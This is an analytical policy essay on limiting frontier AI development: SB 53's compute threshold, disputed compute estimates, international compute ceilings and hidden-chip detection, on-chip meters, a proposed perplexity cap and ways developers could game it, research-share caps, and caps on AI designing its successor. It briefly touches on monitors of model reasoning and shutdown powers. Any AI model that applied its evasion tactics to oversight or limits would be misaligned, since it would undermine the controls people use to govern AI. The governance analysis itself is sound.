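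SB 53 defines a frontier model solely by whether its training compute exceeds a threshold. Most of Anthropic's releases this year were therefore not frontier models under California law, however capable they were. If Anthropic lost control of one of them and it injured someone, that would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the definition covers only frontier models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models, but SB 53 does not let the state require one for a model below the threshold.

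McCandlish said "most", so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and has duties concerning those models.

Nesov's estimates of the compute used to train the Claude Opus 4 models show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. He believes the models are mixtures of experts, so he counts only the parameters active for each token. The totals below come from putting his guesses into the usual formula for training compute.

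| | Earlier guess | Guess after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Above California's line? | Yes | No |

Nesov chose the second set of figures to fit what Anthropic had said, so they do not confirm it. The models' prices and performance had seemed consistent with about four times as much compute, and a regulator who relied on his earlier estimate would have expected SB 53 to cover the models. Buterin wanted participants to be able to check that a rule was being followed, but they cannot check a compute threshold when only the developer has the records.

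David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, puts the figure for leading models at about 10^27, more than ten times what McCandlish reports for most Claude models. Sacks may be describing different models, such as the largest ones at other companies or the ones that developers will train next. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose training the company has put off until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. For the Claude models already released, McCandlish's statement is better evidence because Anthropic has the records, but nobody outside the company has published a check of them.

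Some people expected companies to keep their models just below the limit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* raises this worry about both the compute and revenue thresholds. McCandlish's statement does not show that Anthropic held its models below the limit, since ordinary progress in training methods can also leave no models in a category that lawmakers expected to be well populated.

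Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicted this kind of drift, noting that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 5.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Nesov thinks the latest improvements were larger. He suggests that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, the methods that became available in 2026 could produce an equally good model with 10^26, which is California's threshold.

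SB 53 requires an annual report on whether to change its definitions, and McCandlish's disclosure came a few weeks before the first report was due. The officials writing it would need to know which models fell below the compute threshold, by how much, and whether other developers' models did too, so a figure about "most" models would be of little use to them.

### The argument over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. This would cover any of Anthropic's 2026 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which by Nesov's revised guess include the Opus 4 models. It would also cover a new model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the amount used for Meta's largest Llama model in 2024, even if the new model were no more capable than that Llama, which has long since fallen behind.

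Sacks objects that a threshold this low would impose costs on smaller companies. If compliance cost a hypothetical $1 million per model, it would add about 14 per cent to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate at $7 million, but only 1.4 per cent to the cost of a run ten times as large.

The reply is that Anthropic's line would apply only to large developers. The table shows the effect of that limit, using California's $500 million test and invented companies.

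| Company's revenue | Training compute | Heaviest duties under the current California tests? | With 10^25 and the same revenue test? | With 10^25 alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion | 7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $600 million, mostly from groceries | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $40 million | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| $40 million | 3 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |

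A revenue test resolves most of Sacks's objection because it spares the small company with a model trained using 2 × 10^25 operations from the heaviest duties. The grocery company would still face those duties, even if its AI team is tiny. Bommasani and colleagues saw this problem with using company size as a trigger. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a start-up could become a large developer when a bigger company takes it over.

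The same exemption weakens the proposal as a safety measure. In the last row, a company with ample investment but few customers trains a model well above California's compute threshold and still avoids the heaviest duties. A test based on spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, would work better here because a company has to pay for chips before it earns any revenue.

Whether 10^25 looks low also depends on whose compute figures are right. If leading models use 10^27 operations, Anthropic's threshold is a hundred times lower and will cover many models that nobody would call advanced. If some of the most capable models use 7 × 10^25, as Nesov now guesses for Opus 4, the threshold is about a seventh of what they use. Legislators could ask the large developers for audited compute totals before choosing a number. That would settle more of this disagreement than arguing further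 about what smaller companies can afford.

Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic must already meet the EU's rules at 10^25 FLOP, so an American law with the same threshold would raise its costs less than those of a competitor that sells only in the United States. But the proposal would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, which counts against the idea that it is merely trying to burden its rivals. Sacks, who accused the company in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators, is a venture capitalist, and investors in young technology companies generally benefit from lighter rules. These interests are not evidence of how much compute a model used or what it would cost to comply.

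### How many models a lower line would cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning estimated how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They gave wide ranges, which they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number. The last column uses the earlier invented figure of $200,000 per review.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 per cent range | Cost of reviewing every model |
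|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 81 models | 45 to 148 | $9 million to $30 million |
| 10^25 | 165 models | 103 to 306 | $21 million to $61 million |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models covered, from 165 to 306. The extra expense would be modest for a government if the lower threshold covers dangerous models that the higher one misses, but staffing may be a tighter constraint than money. If each review took two people three months, the 36 staff of the EU's evaluation unit could complete 72 a year by doing nothing else. At that rate, 165 models would take a little over two years and 306 would take more than four, by which time many would be obsolete.

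Anthropic's disclosure gives some reason to doubt the forecast for 10^26. Kumar and Manning extrapolated from outside estimates of how quickly training compute was growing, and Nesov's example suggests such estimates can be several times too high. If other developers have also learned to train leading models with less compute, fewer models than forecast will cross 10^26, and more of the important ones will fall between the two thresholds.

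Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, whereas a fixed threshold covers more each year. But officials would have to know the size of the largest run, so a single secret run could lead them to set the wrong threshold for every developer. If the largest run were 3 × 10^26, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 and would cover a model like Nesov's revised Opus 4, but a run of 10^27 would raise the threshold to 10^26 and exclude that model.

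All these forecasts count models rather than companies, so they overstate the effect of a law limited to large developers. A company with ten models above the threshold could also write one safety framework for all of them, though it would still have to test each model separately.

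## Universal limits on AI development

A badly placed cap does more damage than a badly placed trigger because it forbids harmless work. Several groups have still proposed caps on AI development, mostly because they think time is short. By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leaders of American AI companies increasingly thought that progress might soon have to slow, but none could slow down alone without falling behind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. A common cap would help, since each company gives up less if its rivals must stop at the same point. But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody agrees on what "pacing" AI means, and warns that unless people work out the mechanisms now, policymakers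 will later adopt a flawed one.

### Four ceilings on training compute

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training compute that nobody may exceed: those by Scher and colleagues, Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The fourth column below shows how long a secret data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take to reach each limit.

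| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 hidden chips to reach the ceiling | Includes ways to find hidden chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 days | Yes |
| Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure | 29 days | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years | Yes |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years | No |

The highest proposed ceilings on training compute are a thousand times the lowest, largely because the proposals aim to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous progress while people keep using today's AI. This requires a ceiling below the compute used to train today's leading models; Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 took about 38 times as much as they would allow. They would also limit further training to 10^23 FLOP, since a developer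 could otherwise avoid the ceiling by starting from an already capable model, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

Aguirre would let developers work under licence between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, as would Miotti and colleagues, so their caps of 10^27 block only a large step beyond the models of a few years ago. Both proposals also cap processing speed. A system held to Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 operations per second would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. Ramiah and colleagues set their cap at 10^25, which the EU uses only as a trigger for extra obligations. Hooker objects that nobody can say where a threshold belongs, and this problem is much more serious for a cap than for a trigger.

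To enforce any of these ceilings, governments would have to prevent forbidden training on known chips, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are feasible. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

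Finding hidden chips is harder. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

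Hidden chips matter more when the ceiling is lower. A thousand of them could reach 10^24 operations in a month but would need 80 years to reach 10^27. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is about two servers. Sixteen chips would take five years to reach the proposed ceiling, so the monitoring threshold suits the ceiling, but inspectors would have to find some very small installations. Ramiah and colleagues' proposal has the weakest combination of cap and monitoring, because a hidden site could break the cap within a month and the proposal includes no way to look for one. Aguirre's omission does less harm at 10^27, unless a government hides 100,000 chips, which could reach his ceiling in under ten months.

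The main advantage of a compute ceiling in an emergency is that governments could impose it without first agreeing on which abilities are dangerous. They could also raise it later if it proved too strict, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The main threat to the ceiling is better training methods. If they improve fourfold a year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 10^24 in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open who would run the system and what would happen to violators, questions that the members of the Montreal Protocol had to settle for themselves.

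### Chips that count their own work

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could report or limit their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed.

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but these records don't cover a developer's own data centres. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when the cloud company cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their training.

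A meter inside the chip would be harder to avoid. In one design, by James Petrie, small security blocks hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence to continue. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. Nobody has shown how much this would slow the chip down. The cheapest approach would use counters that H100s already contain, but engineers built those for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

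Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a proper meter, and enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to come into use, for a total of at least five and a half years. If training methods became four times more efficient each year, they would by then be about 2,000 times more efficient, and an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 5 × 10^23. So if governments ordered meters today to enforce the highest ceilings, the forbidden ability might require less computation than even Scher and colleagues' ceiling by the time the meters were in use. Meters would be more useful under a treaty that also slowed research. Because no chip can resist tampering by every government that owns one, the taxonomy recommends hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, an approach nuclear inspectors also use.

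### The case for a perplexity limit

A limit on perplexity would deal directly with better training methods, since it measures what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. A language model in its first stage of training assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that really did come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

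Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 here.

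Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November 2026. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

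Pachocki argues for perplexity because most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a vast amount of data. If so, the perplexity score should reflect better algorithms and cleaner data as well as bigger computers, no matter how much of the research AI carries out. A compute count misses improvements in algorithms and data, as McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better guide than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

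The scores also suggest that there is little time to find something better. Across 13 OpenAI models released since 2022, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (reprinted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, scored about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.7 would take eight years at the old pace and about 14 months at the new one. Pachocki wants developers to have achieved something concrete, such as a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, before they cross a first limit.

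### What a perplexity limit would miss

According to a Japanese summary of his reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan agrees that the score is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
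| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The same problem appears on a smaller scale among Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

A limit could also widen this gap. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. This is the most serious objection to a perplexity cap, because companies could comply with it and still advance by doing more of the reinforcement learning that already works.

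Developers could also cheat under this cap by making a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. A subtler trick might work nearly as well. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.69, inside the range that worries Pachocki, and its developer trains it to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion. Its log-perplexity rises to about 0.89, between those of GPT-4.5 and o3, although it predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before.

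Auditors who could read the training data and code would probably notice that. They would find it harder to judge a change that a company might make for good reasons, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4, though it has predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart's law, observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that they could easily adjust for this, presumably by a method such as counting characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim also thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

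Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the scores fall but not the scores themselves. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily build a shared test. The test would have to stay secret, because a developer who knew its text could train a model to do badly on it.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what companies would do during the delay. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that the cap stopped them from using. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap because a delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and because companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one. But the standard would need an independent referee,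 and Pachocki did not propose one.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki did not want to rely on perplexity alone either, so their views may be closer than they appear in the exchange.

### Capping research instead of models

Unused discoveries would pile up more slowly if companies did less research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. In their example, a company initially uses 64 per cent of its compute for this research and 19 per cent to serve customers.

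The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe a random sample of the projects it says do not make AI more capable.

The best argument for starting now is that companies can set up these records without waiting for a treaty or a new chip, and almost any other limit would depend on the records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that a company can evade nearly any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

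The scheme depends on sorting research correctly from other uses of compute. Larsen and Dean count as research any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that they cannot define this category precisely. For instance, studying why a model gives false answers may help auditors catch deception and also make the model more capable. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say the basic method would not stop companies that wanted to cheat, but that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent for research, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

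The cap also limits research to a share of a company's compute, so the permitted amount grows with the total. If the company in the example doubled its total compute every year, 15 per cent would equal its original research budget after a little over two years. Larsen and Dean intend the cap only to buy time for a more durable agreement, so this growth matters less than the sorting does.

How much a cap helps depends largely on where the freed compute goes. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of compute rises from 19 to 51 per cent, while the share for other research, which includes safety work, rises only from 4 to 11. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to ask whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The model assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving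 compute from customers to safety work early on reduced that chance to 51 per cent, and the best rule that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. This suggests that a cap could waste much of the year it gains if the freed compute goes mostly to customers, though the probabilities are assumptions, so the result can't show that slowing research is pointless.

### A cap on AI that designs its successor

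In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended a more direct limit. The state would be able to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. It could also order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also proposed a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement.

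The argument for giving officials the power to impose a cap is that legislatures move slowly. The EU has gone more than two years without changing one number in its AI Act, and AI systems doing AI research could make a lot of progress in that time. Officials who already had the power could impose a cap within days, though their first attempt might be crude.

Lawmakers would first have to decide what to limit. If the law covered only AI development with no human input, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each design. The law could instead limit the share of research that AI does, which is one of the things Anthropic now measures. But an AI system that writes 95 per cent of the code while people choose the experiments may be under better control than one that writes half the code and chooses the experiments itself. Someone would therefore have to judge how much control people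 still had, which would make the cap what lawyers call a standard rather than a rule.

Whoever made that judgment would also need evidence that companies prefer to keep secret. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. California would therefore need a legal right to see such material and a way to act on it without publishing it. Two recent state laws might help supply inspectors. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.
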